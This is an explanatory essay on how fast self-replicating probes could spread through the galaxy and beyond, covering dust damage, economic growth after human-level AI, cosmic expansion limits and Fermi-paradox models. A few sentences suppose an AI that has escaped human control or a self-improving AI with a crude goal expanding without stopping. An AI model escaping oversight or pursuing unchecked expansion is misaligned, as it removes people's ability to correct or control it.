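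Flying slower would reduce the danger from dust. At 0.1c, a probe can survive hitting grains over 1,000 times heavier than at 0.99c, and heavy grains are much rarer. Under the study's assumptions about grain sizes, the distance it can safely travel grows about 370-fold, to more than a million light-years, so most probes could cross the galaxy in one flight. At 0.5c, the safe distance would be around 70,000 light-years, enough for most routes if a few spare probes are sent. Dust might rule out a crossing in 100,000 years but still allow one in 200,000 to a million years.

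Sandberg would rather keep the speed and add a shield. Based on unpublished calculations, he believes armour built atom by atom could protect a fast probe between stars. He also suggests flying above the plane of the galaxy, since most of the dust lies in a disc about 3,000 light-years thick. *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium* (2016) calculates that on a flight to Alpha Centauri, atoms of gas would damage a quartz surface to a depth of about a tenth of a millimetre and dust would leave many craters. Graphite would resist the gas better because it carries the heat away. But as *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (2020) points out, nobody has tested a dust impact near light speed, because no accelerator can bring a grain to that speed.

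The uncertainty about dust affects how many galaxies a fleet could reach. Armstrong and Sandberg warn that with ten times as many large grains, leaving our small group of galaxies would become problematic. Sandberg's later statement is more hopeful and fits their formula better: doubling the dust halves the safe distance, so even 36 times as much would leave the surrounding supercluster within reach. The most distant galaxies would still be impractical, because with ten times the dust, each would need hundreds of trillions of probes at 0.99c. Slower probes would survive but reach fewer galaxies, 116 million at 0.5c compared with 4.13 billion at 0.99c.

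Aiming matters for a similar reason. From 5 billion light-years away, a galaxy the size of the Milky Way looks as wide as a small coin a kilometre away, which is not a difficult target in itself. But a galaxy drifting at 300 kilometres a second could move 5 million light-years during the flight, about 50 times its own width. Sandberg told Muehlhauser that the study assumed the probes knew where they were going. In *Space races* he explicitly assumes that the builders can predict a target's position well enough to need only small corrections on the way.

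Sending extra probes doesn't protect against a wrong prediction, because all 40 would miss. A probe could watch its target and correct its course, but then its sensors, power supply and thrusters would have to work for billions of years. This conflicts with the study's remark that a probe's contents can lie inert during the flight. The study's assumption that a probe repairs damage from small grains also conflicts with that remark. Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, notes that people have almost no evidence of how machines age beyond about 50 years. Solder joints and thin films change slowly even when unused, and the repair equipment ages too. If probes wore out after 10,000 years, for example, they could not travel between galaxies. Within a galaxy, they would have to travel in short hops, and the pauses between hops would again add to the crossing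 time.

Marinko, who worked in industrial process engineering, has stronger doubts about copying. A furnace needs a lining that withstands extreme heat, and making the lining requires a furnace. Almost all electrical wire on Earth has plastic insulation, which depends on a petrochemical industry. Ore sorting relies on gravity, water and air, which an asteroid does not provide. In *What the Comments Taught Me* (2026), Marinko also answers the argument from living things, on which the 30-gram replicator depends. He argues that an organism tolerates huge errors, loses most of its offspring and lives where water and air bring it materials, whereas a probe has to smelt its materials from ore and build particular parts to fine tolerances and on schedule.

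 He was speaking of plants in general, but the point applies equally to the study's acorn.

Armstrong says that many people find a 30-gram replicator ridiculous, but that it is unclear whether they think it too heavy or too light. A heavier replicator only needs more energy, but a replicator that cannot make all its own parts never launches a second generation. That would rule out filling other galaxies, because a replicator arriving there has to build a whole swarm from local rock.

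A factory's ability to copy itself matters less for reaching the stars of the Milky Way. One 500-tonne factory for each of its 250 billion stars would add up to less than a millionth of Mercury's mass. An industry around the Sun could build them all and launch them with their chips and bearings already on board, so machines could reach every star without any of these factories copying itself. The machines at home would still have to multiply enormously, but nearby factories and engineers on Earth could supply the parts they couldn't yet make.

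## Economic models of the time from human-level AI to the first launches

An AI in a data centre can design a starship, but building one takes mines, factories and power stations. Preparation time depends on when AI can run such industry without human workers and how fast the industry then grows. Today, extra factories are of little use without extra workers. But once machines can do all the work, including building more machines, industry can grow as fast as it can copy itself.

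Barlow and Wiley only guessed at the preparation time. Since 2025, several researchers have tried to calculate the copying speed from data on existing factories.

### Three stages of automated industry

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue that physical industry will speed up later than AI software, and more slowly at first. Once developers have trained a powerful AI, they can run millions of copies immediately, but building millions of robots takes years.

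In the first stage, people still do the physical work while AI tells them how, for instance by watching through a phone camera. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that output would rise roughly tenfold by multiplying three gains: twofold from bringing ordinary workers closer to the best, threefold from running every firm as well as the top firms, and twofold from office workers moving into manual jobs. This estimate is probably too high. US labour statistics show that a factory more productive than nine in ten others produces only about 50 percent more than the average factory from the same inputs, and part of that gap comes from location and pricing. Twice as many workers would also need more machines.

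In the second stage, robots replace the people, and factories build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the stock of machines could then double in about a year with present technology. In one of their calculations, they use figures for American manufacturers, who added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that value took the form of new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years, and better management by AI might halve that time.

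The other calculation is of how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A robot that worked day and night, at twice an average worker's pace, would do about $240,000 worth of work a year. It would cost about $100,000, which it would earn back in five months. The delays and expense of building new factories in a hurry would stretch this to one or two years, but cheap AI labour would bring it back to about one.

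Both calculations are rough, and elsewhere in the note Davidson and Hadshar put the first doublings at "a few years". They point out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years. But those industries were small and could draw steel, power and workers from a much larger economy. Doubling all the mines, power stations and factories at once is harder.

The third stage depends on very small machines, which can build copies of themselves faster than large ones. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the limit on doubling time. The comparison shows that something with a brain can multiply that fast, but it is weaker evidence about industry, because flies find their food ready-made and don't have to build their own power supply.

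Davidson and Hadshar also extrapolate from falling costs. In many industries, the cost of a product halves with every one to five doublings of production, and robots that cost half as much to build would multiply twice as fast. Going from today's 100,000 or so humanoid robots to enough robots to use 5 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth would be a billionfold increase in production. If costs halve every three doublings, the doubling time falls from a year to a few hours over that increase. If they halve at every doubling, it falls below a second, which shows that this trend cannot continue that far.

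The billionfold increase is also misleading because it starts from the very few humanoid robots that exist now. Industry as a whole could grow only about 500-fold before it used the same share of sunlight. On the middle cost curve, that growth would shorten its doubling time to six or seven weeks.

### How fast a whole economy can copy itself

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) summarizes calculations that include mines and power stations as well as factories. The calculations use input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. The entry for aluminium, for example, shows how much ore, electricity and machining the industry uses. Companion tables list each industry's buildings and equipment. In 1945, the economist Wassily Leontief, who developed the method, used it to predict American steel needs in 1950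 to within a couple of percent.

Von Neumann also worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow. If nobody consumes anything, each industry's output has three uses: materials for other industries, replacements for worn-out equipment, and new equipment. In symbols,

x = A x + D x + g B x

where x lists the yearly output of every industry and g is the growth rate. A gives the materials that each industry uses up per unit of output, D the equipment it wears out and B the equipment it needs. The solution gives the maximum growth rate and the mix of industries that achieves it, which is heavy on machinery, metals and construction.

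The calculation would be simple if a single product served as both material and machinery. Suppose that producing one tonne a year requires 0.8 tonnes of installed machinery, uses up 0.3 tonnes as material and wears out 0.1 tonnes of the machinery. The remaining 0.6 tonnes equals 75 percent of the machinery in place, so g is 0.75 a year and the industry doubles in about 11 months.

Binder gets a similar answer for the real economy, with no new technology except AI that can do human work. He adds robots at $30,000 each and the computers to run them. He also allows for costlier mining and for delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. The doubling time is between nine and about 14 months, depending on how many hours a week the factories run. If people consumed half the output, the doubling time would be about 20 months.

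Today's economy has too many consumer goods and too few machine tools for this. *The AI industrial explosion part 2 transition dynamics*, from the same series, finds that energy production could not double in the first two years after full automation. The first doubling would take about four years and the second about two.

Binder then allows production methods to change, using only techniques that exist or once existed. Factories no longer need offices, canteens or driver's cabs. Equipment can be cheap and short-lived, because in an economy that doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years soon becomes a negligible part of the total. Some old methods also become attractive again. A 1947 steel mill used more workers and less machinery per tonne than a modern one, which is an advantage when robots are cheap and machinery limits growth. With such changes, his central estimate is a doubling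 time of four to eight months.

Energy limits growth the most. If the whole economy ran on today's solar panels, electricity generation would take about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself, counting everything its suppliers need, compared with about a month for machine-tool makers. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would therefore double in closer to two years than one. Binder proposes a much lighter solar power system with panels that last one year instead of 25. He calculates that such a system could double in about 16 days, including storage, 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the factories and construction delays.

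This limit applies to energy alone. Even if energy were free, today's other industries would keep the whole economy from doubling faster than every five or six months. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and computer chips might slow growth further, because they depend on long supply chains that are hard to analyse from basic physics.

The tables also describe industry on Earth. For the reasons Marinko gives, a factory in the asteroid belt would need different methods for much of what it makes, and nobody has data on those methods. A self-replicating probe would have to fit the essential work of hundreds of industries into one shipment. Fast growth on Earth would not by itself solve that problem, though it would supply workers, energy and test sites for the effort.

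The method also doesn't predict what the machines' owners will do. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that the series shows an industrial explosion is possible but contains little about how likely it is. That seems fair, since the model assumes full automation and heavy reinvestment.

### Forty-four doublings to the Sun's output

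The world uses energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶. The number of doublings between them is

log₂(3.8 × 10²⁶ / 2 × 10¹³) = about 44

If industry doubled every year, it would be using the Sun's whole output in 44 years. At 3 percent annual growth, a doubling takes more than 23 years, so the same increase would take about 1,000 years.

Most of those doublings would have to happen in space. About 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach Earth, and industry's power use would reach 5 percent of that after nine doublings and match it after 13. Other energy sources could supplement sunlight, but their waste heat would warm the planet. The 44-year figure therefore assumes that industry keeps doubling every year after it leaves Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg's 31-year schedule for a Mercury swarm is somewhat faster, since the swarm would have to double about every seven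 months on average.

A first launch needs far less energy. Accelerating a 1,600-tonne fusion probe, with its 500-tonne replicator, to 0.1c would take about 14 months of the world's present energy use, if the launcher wasted none. After nine doublings of energy use, it would take 20 hours. A bare 500-tonne factory moving at 0.01c has as much kinetic energy as the world now uses in 31 hours, though it would still need some way to stop. Present energy supplies would therefore be enough to launch a few slow probes, and the hard part is making a factory and an engine that work.

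### The case for slow growth

Economists generally expect much less growth. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI specialists, highly accurate forecasters and the public. Each group's median forecast was 2.5 percent annual growth for the United States in 2030. In a scenario of rapid progress, where by 2030 AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and robots can work in any factory, economists forecast 3.5 percent annual growth by 2050.

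The economists were very unsure how fast the economy would grow. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, they thought there was an 80 percent chance that growth would be between 1 and 7 percent. Some pointed out that productivity rose only decades after electricity, cars or personal computers spread. Others noted that power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build, or that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

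The most developed theory of slow growth concerns "weak links", tasks that hold everything else back. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of these tasks. He makes a comparison with computers, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). A desk computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times more productive.

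Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, built this idea into a model of the US economy. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), their results include output only 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), objects that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine, and expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040.

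Binder replies to the weak-link argument that even if people must still do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can all move to that one, so output can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. He expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then. But 20-fold growth is only a little over four doublings. If the remaining tasks took another century to automate, growth would stall long before industry filled even a small part of the solar system.

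His better reply is that many weak links lie outside the machinery that copies itself. A shortage of babysitters, doctors or lawyers can hold down gross domestic product (GDP) while robots keep building factories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also separates physical expansion from GDP growth. So the economists and Binder are partly forecasting different things, and physical output matters more than GDP for building starships.

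In Binder's mature economy, buildings take months to finish, whereas economists in the survey expected power stations and factories to take years. In his model, energy production still doubles within seven years of full automation even if new capital takes a year to come into use and only 30 percent of output is invested. Multi-year delays at every stage would slow that growth much more.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organizations will be the main limit on how fast society changes. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They also report a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected research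 papers that AI agents had produced.

The second point is mostly about when human-level AI will arrive, but the first would still apply afterwards, at least while people decide what to build. Binder replies that slow adoption would delay the expansion by a few years, since an AI worker fits into an existing firm more like a skilled recruit than a new kind of machine. Regulation could slow it further, but he thinks no country could stop it alone, because a country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than its neighbours.

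He may be too quick to dismiss regulation. A single permissive country would still need chips, ores and machine tools from elsewhere, and its trading partners could refuse to sell them. Human institutions would hinder an AI less if it had escaped human control, but it would still need factories before it could build anything.

### The missing engineering estimates

Growth rates don't account for how hard the necessary technologies are to invent. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) points out that people have thought a lot about how capable AI might become but very little about how hard it is to build a Dyson swarm or an interstellar probe. One of its examples is the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who argues that a vast population of superhuman AIs would probably develop "near-light-speed spacecraft" within a year or two.

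Epoch AI does not claim that this is wrong. It proposes choosing a specific machine, stating how many AI workers there are and how fast they think, and estimating how long they would take to develop it. The only public example it knows of is Binder's work on solar power. Armstrong and Sandberg worked out the physics of probes without specifying the AI that would design them.

The essay answers the objection that such work is guesswork with two early calculations that proved right. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. The writer Arthur C. Clarke described communication satellites about 19 years before they were used. The essay concedes that it chose successful examples. Both cases also show that a sound design can precede the hardware by decades, although AI workers might shorten the delay.

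Nobody has estimated how long after human-level AI the first self-replicating probes could be launched. AI might design a compact factory quickly but still need years of trials with furnaces, bearings and chip-making equipment in space. More workers could run more trials at once, but some tests, such as a ten-year wear test, would take just as long unless engineers trusted an accelerated version. Preparation could therefore take longer than we would expect from industrial growth alone.

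### How much the dispute changes

The table shows how long it would take to reach two levels of energy use at constant growth rates, assuming energy use grows as fast as the economy. Economists rarely forecast growth beyond 2050, so the slow cases extend the forecast rates past that year.

| Growth assumption | Doubling time | 5 percent of Earth's sunlight | The Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
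| Binder, improved methods | 4–8 months | 3–6 years | 15–29 years |
| Davidson and Hadshar, present technology | 1 year | 9 years | 44 years |
| Binder, today's solar panels | about 2 years | 18 years | 88 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, fastest scenario, 13% a year | 5.7 years | 51 years | 250 years |
| Economists, rapid AI progress, 3.5% a year | 20 years | 180 years | 890 years |
| Economists, overall forecast, 2.5% a year | 28 years | 250 years | 1,240 years |

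Binder's slow start would add about four years to the one-year case. The difference between the top and bottom rows matters a great deal to anyone alive when human-level AI arrives, but it has little effect on when machines reach the far side of the galaxy. Even at the speed of light, the crossing takes 100,000 years, so 1,000 years of preparation adds only 1 percent. At 0.1c, it adds 0.1 percent, and increasing the probe's speed to 0.101c would save about 10,000 years, ten times the delay.

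A permanent halt would matter much more than slow growth, though it would have to come early or prevent a key invention. If weak links stopped all growth at 20 times today's output, a Dyson swarm could not be built, but three weeks of the world's energy would still be enough to launch the 1,600-tonne fusion probe. Self-replicating probes would never leave, however much energy the economy produced, if nobody ever built a factory that could copy itself from asteroid rock or if governments permanently banned launches.

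## How cosmic expansion limits what can ever be reached

Within the Milky Way, starting later only delays arrival. But most other galaxies are moving away from us, and machines can never reach those that are far enough away.

A galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast. Cosmologists conclude that the space between galaxies is stretching, which moves them apart like dots on a stretched rubber band. If we trace the expansion backwards, everything comes together about 13.8 billion years ago, at the Big Bang. Nobody knows why the expansion began. Gravity overcomes it on small scales, so stars, galaxies and groups of galaxies don't expand. The Milky Way and Andromeda belong to the Local Group, which has 55 known galaxies by Ord's count, and machines could travel among these at any time.

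Matter's gravity slows the expansion. But in 1998, two teams of astronomers announced that the expansion is speeding up, as *Limits and epistemological barriers to the human knowledge of the natural world* (2023) recounts. The usual explanation is dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills space and pushes it apart. In the standard model of cosmology, matter thins out as space grows, but dark energy keeps the same density, so matter had the stronger effect until about 7.5 billion years after the Big Bang, and dark energy has had the stronger effect since. Ord calculates that distances between groups of galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years.

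### The limit for light

Cosmologists describe the stretching with a scale factor, a, which is 1 today and will be 2 when distances have doubled. Dividing a distance by the scale factor gives the comoving distance, which is the distance as measured today. On this scale, distant galaxies stay almost still, so it works like a fixed map. But travel across the map gets slower. Once distances have doubled, a light-year of travel covers only half a light-year on the map. For a front moving at speed v past the galaxies around it,

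comoving distance covered = ∫ v / a(t) dt

The integral adds up v/a over every moment from launch to arrival. If distances doubled every 12 billion years from now on, light leaving today would cover 8.7 billion light-years on the map in the first 12 billion years, 4.3 billion in the next 12 billion, and 2.2 billion in the 12 billion after that. Because the steps keep halving, the total would never exceed 17.3 billion light-years. The real limit is slightly lower because space is currently expanding a little faster than in this example. Ord puts it at 16.5 billion light-years, and *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson 2022) gives 16.6 billion, based on slightly different measurements.

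This limit, about 16.5 billion light-years away, is the edge of the reachable universe. We can see much farther, out to about 46 billion light-years, because light from the most distant regions set out when they were much closer. The reachable universe makes up (16.5 / 46.4)³, or less than 5 percent, of the volume we can see. Ord estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies, more than Armstrong and Sandberg's count, which includes only bright ones.

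Light sent from here can reach galaxies somewhat beyond about 14.4 billion light-years, the distance at which galaxies start to recede faster than light. The space the light has already crossed keeps stretching, which adds to its distance from us, so the light too can recede from us faster than one light-year per year. Ord points out that even some astronomers mistakenly put the limit of what light can reach at 14.4 billion light-years.

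### Coasting and relaunching

A coasting probe loses speed relative to the galaxies around it, because each one it passes is moving away from the launch point faster than the one before. Its momentum relative to them falls in proportion to 1/a, where a is the scale factor of the universe.

A probe launched at 0.5c will be passing galaxies at only 0.28c in about 11 billion years, when cosmic distances have doubled. By then it will have covered about 3.1 billion light-years, measured in today's distances. It will cover only another 1.2 billion in all the time that follows, so it can never reach galaxies that are now more than 4.3 billion light-years away.

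If machines stop at galaxies along the way and relaunch at 0.5c, the front of their expansion always covers half the distance that light does, and it can reach about 8.3 billion light-years. Sandberg reported calculations, based on older measurements of cosmic expansion, that put the limit at 4.0 billion light-years for machines that coast and 7.7 billion for machines that relaunch.

The table uses Ord's values for the expansion. The last two columns assume that the front relaunches often enough to keep its speed.

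| Launch speed | Farthest reach, coasting (light-years) | Farthest reach, relaunching (light-years) | Share of the reachable universe | Galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 0.8 billion | 1.65 billion | 0.1% | 20 million |
| 0.5c | 4.3 billion | 8.3 billion | 12.5% | 2.5 billion |
| 0.8c | 8.1 billion | 13.2 billion | 51% | 10 billion |
| 0.99c | 14.2 billion | 16.3 billion | 97% | 19 billion |

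Speed therefore matters far more between galaxies than within the Milky Way. A probe travelling at 0.1c takes only about ten times as long as light to cross our galaxy, but a front expanding at that speed beyond it reaches only one in every 1,000 galaxies that light could reach. To escape the Milky Way from Earth's position, a probe needs about 0.2 percent of the speed of light, several times the speed of Tipler's 1980 rocket.

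The pauses that dominated many of the earlier estimates hardly matter between galaxies. At 0.5c, a hop of 60 million light-years takes 120 million years, so even a million-year stop would add less than 1 percent. Detours add little too. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2016) took the positions of 44,215 galaxies from a large computer simulation and found the shortest route to each from a home galaxy, with no hop longer than 60 million light-years. On average, the routes were only 1.1 percent longer than straight lines.

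But relaunching every 60 million light-years takes more than 130 generations of machines to go 8 billion light-years, compared with two or three for Armstrong and Sandberg's direct launches. Stopping once every billion years is a reasonable compromise, because it keeps nearly all of the extra distance with far fewer stops.

### How an expanding front would grow

Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, compares expanding civilizations to bubbles forming and growing in a liquid that is turning to vapour. Civilizations appear at random places and times, and a few of them send self-replicating probes in all directions. The probes from each of these civilizations spread outward in a growing sphere. A second front follows some way behind the probes, where machines have had time to put the local matter to use. Olson assumes only that the few civilizations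 that expand this way would end up with nearly all the resources, not that most would do so. Such an expansion might start by accident, if somebody switched on a self-improving AI with a crude goal and it found no reason to stop at the edge of its galaxy.

The model assumes that the machines do not improve after launch, which is questionable over billions of years. But even better engines could not take the front past the farthest distance light could reach.

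*Capturing the cosmos*, Olson's essay for the magazine Aeon, describes how a single front would grow if it set out today. It would overtake galaxies at an increasing rate for about 19 billion years, then at a decreasing rate. The sphere's surface grows, so each step outwards takes in more galaxies, but the expansion of space makes each step shorter on the map. By the formula above, the rate peaks at about two-thirds of the final distance, when the front has reached 30 percent of the galaxies it will ever reach. The timing is the same at any constant speed, because speed changes the size of the final sphere but not the fraction of the final distance covered by a given time.

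On Ord's figures, the front gets to half of the galaxies it will ever reach within 30 billion years, 90 percent within 60 billion and 99 percent within 100 billion. Small stars will still be shining then, and new ones will still be forming. About 150 billion years from now, space will be expanding too fast for even light to get from the Local Group to its nearest neighbours. Any machines in other groups would keep running, but each group would be cut off from the others.

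Contact with home would end much earlier for most of them. A colony founded late and far away can never get a message back, because the space in between grows too fast. With a front at speed v, given as a fraction of c, Olson's formula for the farthest colony that can exchange n one-way messages with home is

distance = v × 16.6 billion light-years / (1 + v × n)

If the front expands at 0.5c, a new colony can report home only if it lies within 5.5 billion light-years, which excludes 70 percent of the galaxies the front will eventually reach. If the front moves at close to light speed, colonies in seven out of eight of the galaxies it reaches can never report home. At 0.5c, a colony must be within 4.2 billion light-years to send a question and receive an answer, so Barlow's rule that colonies must keep asking Earth for permission could not work beyond that distance.

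This also affects how far an AI would want to go. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence that cares only about its home planet might still collect distant resources, for instance to run calculations or build defences. Olson replies that galaxies from which nothing can be sent home are useless to such a machine, so it should stop before reaching most of the space it could reach. That seems right as long as every colony keeps the original goal. If each colony decides for itself to take the next empty galaxy, expansion continues to the physical limit.

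Another civilization could stop the front sooner. In the 2016 paper, Olson assumes that two civilizations expand at the same speed and that whichever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. If we saw the first signs of such an expansion 3 billion light-years away and launched probes at once, a front moving at 0.5c would already be halfway here, because it kept moving while the light traveled to us. By Olson's formula, we would get about 35 percent of the galaxies we could otherwise have reached, or 6 percent if both fronts moved at 0.9c. Nobody has seen any such expansion, so the figures in the table assume that there are no other expanding civilizations.

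### What a delay costs

The reachable universe shrinks by about one light-year in radius each year, and Ord works out that about three galaxies pass permanently out of reach in that time. The proportion is tiny:

3 × 1 / 16.5 billion = about 1 part in 5 billion a year

The factor of three appears because volume grows with the cube of the radius. A century's delay would lose about one galaxy in 50 million. In the slowest of the economic forecasts above, industry takes 1,240 years to use the Sun's whole output, and a delay that long would lose about one galaxy in 4 million. It would take a delay of some 50 million years to lose 1 percent. Ord estimates that waiting a billion years would lose roughly 20 percent, and waiting 10 billion years roughly 80 percent.

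These shares are much the same for any speed above about 0.02c, so a small gain in speed can easily outweigh a delay. A front expanding at 0.5c would have to go only about a metre per second faster to make up for a century's wait. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) concludes that the loss from delay does not justify haste.

In absolute numbers, however, the loss from delay is very large. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Bostrom estimates how many lives could be supported by starlight that now goes unused. He assumes that our local supercluster has 10¹³ stars and that machines around each could do 10⁴² calculations a second. If a human brain does 10¹⁷ a second, each star could support 10²⁵ simulated people. Every century of delay would then mean losing 10³⁸ possible lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. Even counting only biological people, with 10 billion around each star, he puts the loss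 at more than 10 trillion lives a second.

Bostrom argues that preventing disaster matters more than hurrying, even though delay puts some galaxies out of reach. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent lasts years or decades. A disaster that stopped the spread would lose everything. On his figures, cutting the chance of such a disaster by one percentage point would justify waiting more than 10 million years.

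Bostrom's argument assumes that lives that never come to exist count as a loss. He accepts that someone who cares mainly about people already alive has more reason to want the technology soon, since those people might die before it arrives. The physical loss is small whichever view one holds.

The loss of starlight may also matter less than Bostrom's opening suggests. Ord notes that stars turn less than 0.1 percent of their mass into light, so the light already emitted would be a small loss to machines that could extract much more energy from matter, for example by dropping it into black holes.

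### Why there is no finishing date

On known physics, machines will never fill the whole universe. More than 95 percent of the galaxies in the region we can see are already out of reach, and cosmologists think that more galaxies lie beyond it in every direction. Even the reachable part has no exact finishing date, because a front keeps getting closer to its limit without reaching it. A time estimate therefore needs a smaller goal, such as 99 percent of the galaxies a front can reach, or the Local Group, which fast probes would fill within 20 million years according to Olson's essay.

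The weakest part of this conclusion is its assumption about dark energy, whose nature is unknown. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, its pressure divided by its energy density. The standard model sets w at exactly −1, which keeps the density constant, and measurements agreed to within about 10 percent when Ord wrote in 2021. If w is somewhere between −1 and −1/3, the limit would move, but the expansion would still accelerate and only a finite number of galaxies would be within reach.

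Recent observations have made it less certain that dark energy is constant. In March 2025, the team running the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps millions of galaxies, reported that its data, combined with other observations, fit better with dark energy that weakens over time than with constant dark energy. The evidence fell short of the standard physicists require for a discovery. It also covers only the past, and the trend may not hold for the next 100 billion years.

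If dark energy weakened enough for w to rise above −1/3 and stay there, the acceleration would end and a front could eventually reach any galaxy. Ord doubts that this would give a civilization unlimited resources, because most matter may decay before machines arrive, and in a large enough universe they would sooner or later meet other civilizations on every side. If w stayed below −1, the expansion would tear apart galaxies, planets and finally atoms after a finite time, so machines would have less time than the standard model allows.

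Even if the expansion of the universe were not accelerating, machines could never finish spreading through an infinite universe, because there would always be more galaxies to reach. They could finish only if the universe were finite and its expansion slowed enough for them to reach every part of it.

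## What the absence of visible expansion by others shows

By most earlier estimates, self-replicating probes that left another star in this galaxy a billion years ago should have reached the Sun long before people existed. Hart and Tipler took the absence of such probes as evidence that no other civilizations exist.

The argument assumes that spreading is quick, that somebody started early enough, and that we would notice the result. We notice nothing, so at least one of these assumptions is false. Perhaps nobody started, or spreading is much harder than the estimates suggest. The machines might also be here unnoticed, or Earth might lie in one of the empty regions that appear in some simulations. The travel times in the earlier estimates could still be right if nobody started, but they are far too optimistic if many started and failed.

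### How few waves would fill the universe

Kipping extends the argument to other galaxies, whose machines have also had time to get here. In his model, a wave of machines occasionally starts in some galaxy and expands in every direction. A galaxy counts as filled once a wave has started in it or reached it, and from then on no new observers like us appear there. Kipping does not assume that a filled galaxy looks different from outside.

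The model has three parameters: how often a galaxy starts a wave (the spawn rate), how fast the front moves, and the earliest date at which waves can start. Together they give the filled fraction:

f = 1 − exp(−s × N)

Here s is the share of galaxies that have ever started a wave, which is the spawn rate multiplied by the time available. N is the number of galaxies that the average wave has reached by now. The exponential accounts for overlap between waves. When s × N is 1, waves have reached each galaxy once on average, but some galaxies have been reached two or three times and 37 percent have not been reached at all.

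If space did not expand, N would be

N = (π/3) × n × (u × T)³

where n is the number of galaxies per unit of volume, u the front speed and T the time since waves could first start. Kipping assumes one galaxy for every cube of space about 15 million light-years across. At 0.1c, with 6.5 billion years available, the average wave would have reached about 83,000 galaxies, and half the universe would be full if one galaxy in 120,000 had started a wave. In fact galaxies used to be closer together, so early waves reached more of them. With this included, Kipping's answer is one in 240,000.

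The 6.5 billion years come from a cautious guess about when the first civilizations arose. The star Kepler-444 is about 11 billion years old and has five planets smaller than Earth, so rocky planets existed within 2.8 billion years of the Big Bang. Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce a technological species. Adding the two periods gives a late start, 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang, or about 6.5 billion years ago. Kipping finds an early start, 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, more realistic because Kepler-444's planets were probably not the first and evolution elsewhere may have been faster. But the early start requires either planets that formed almost immediately or evolution much faster than Earth's, so the late start is the safer assumption.

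The table follows from Kipping's results and the formula.

| Front speed | Earliest waves, after the Big Bang | Half the universe filled if waves start in | 99.9% filled if waves start in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 7.3 billion years | 1 galaxy in 240,000 | 1 in 24,000 |
| 0.1c | 4.5 billion years | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Near c | 4.5 billion years | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 million |

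One galaxy in 240,000 is about one star in 24 quadrillion. Speed matters greatly because a front moving ten times as fast fills 1,000 times the volume in the same time. The change from empty to full is also abrupt. If a given number of waves would fill half the universe, ten times as many would fill 99.9 percent of it, and a tenth as many would fill only 7 percent.

Kipping calls this a fine-tuning problem because the spawn rate has to be very small, around one wave per 10²⁰ stars every billion years, to produce a universe like the one we see. He compares it to the cosmological constant, but concedes that a spawn rate is not a fundamental constant. The comparison seems strained, because a rate of exactly zero would fit just as well and would need no tuning if such machines are impossible or nobody wants them.

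Every wave in the model also keeps going at full speed for billions of years, but it is doubtful that real waves would. A reader commenting on Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), an article about Kipping's paper, objects that such calculations cannot show whether a machine made of real materials would survive the journey and keep copying itself. The calculation therefore limits only how often waves succeed, and failed attempts could be far more common.

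### When expanding civilizations would meet

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates when our descendants would meet an alien civilization. It models "grabby" civilizations, which expand at a constant speed, visibly change the space they occupy, prevent other civilizations from arising there, and stop only where they meet each other.

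Their model is based on "hard steps", evolutionary changes so unlikely that each would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. If life needs n such steps, the chance of completing them all by time t grows as tⁿ. With six steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64.

On the rare planets where every step succeeds, the steps tend to be evenly spaced, and the habitable time left after the last one is about as long as the gap between steps. Earth should stay habitable for about 5.4 billion years in total. About 1.1 billion remain, which suggests four steps, but life appeared within about 0.4 billion years, which suggests twelve. Hanson and colleagues use six as their middle value and consider three to twelve plausible.

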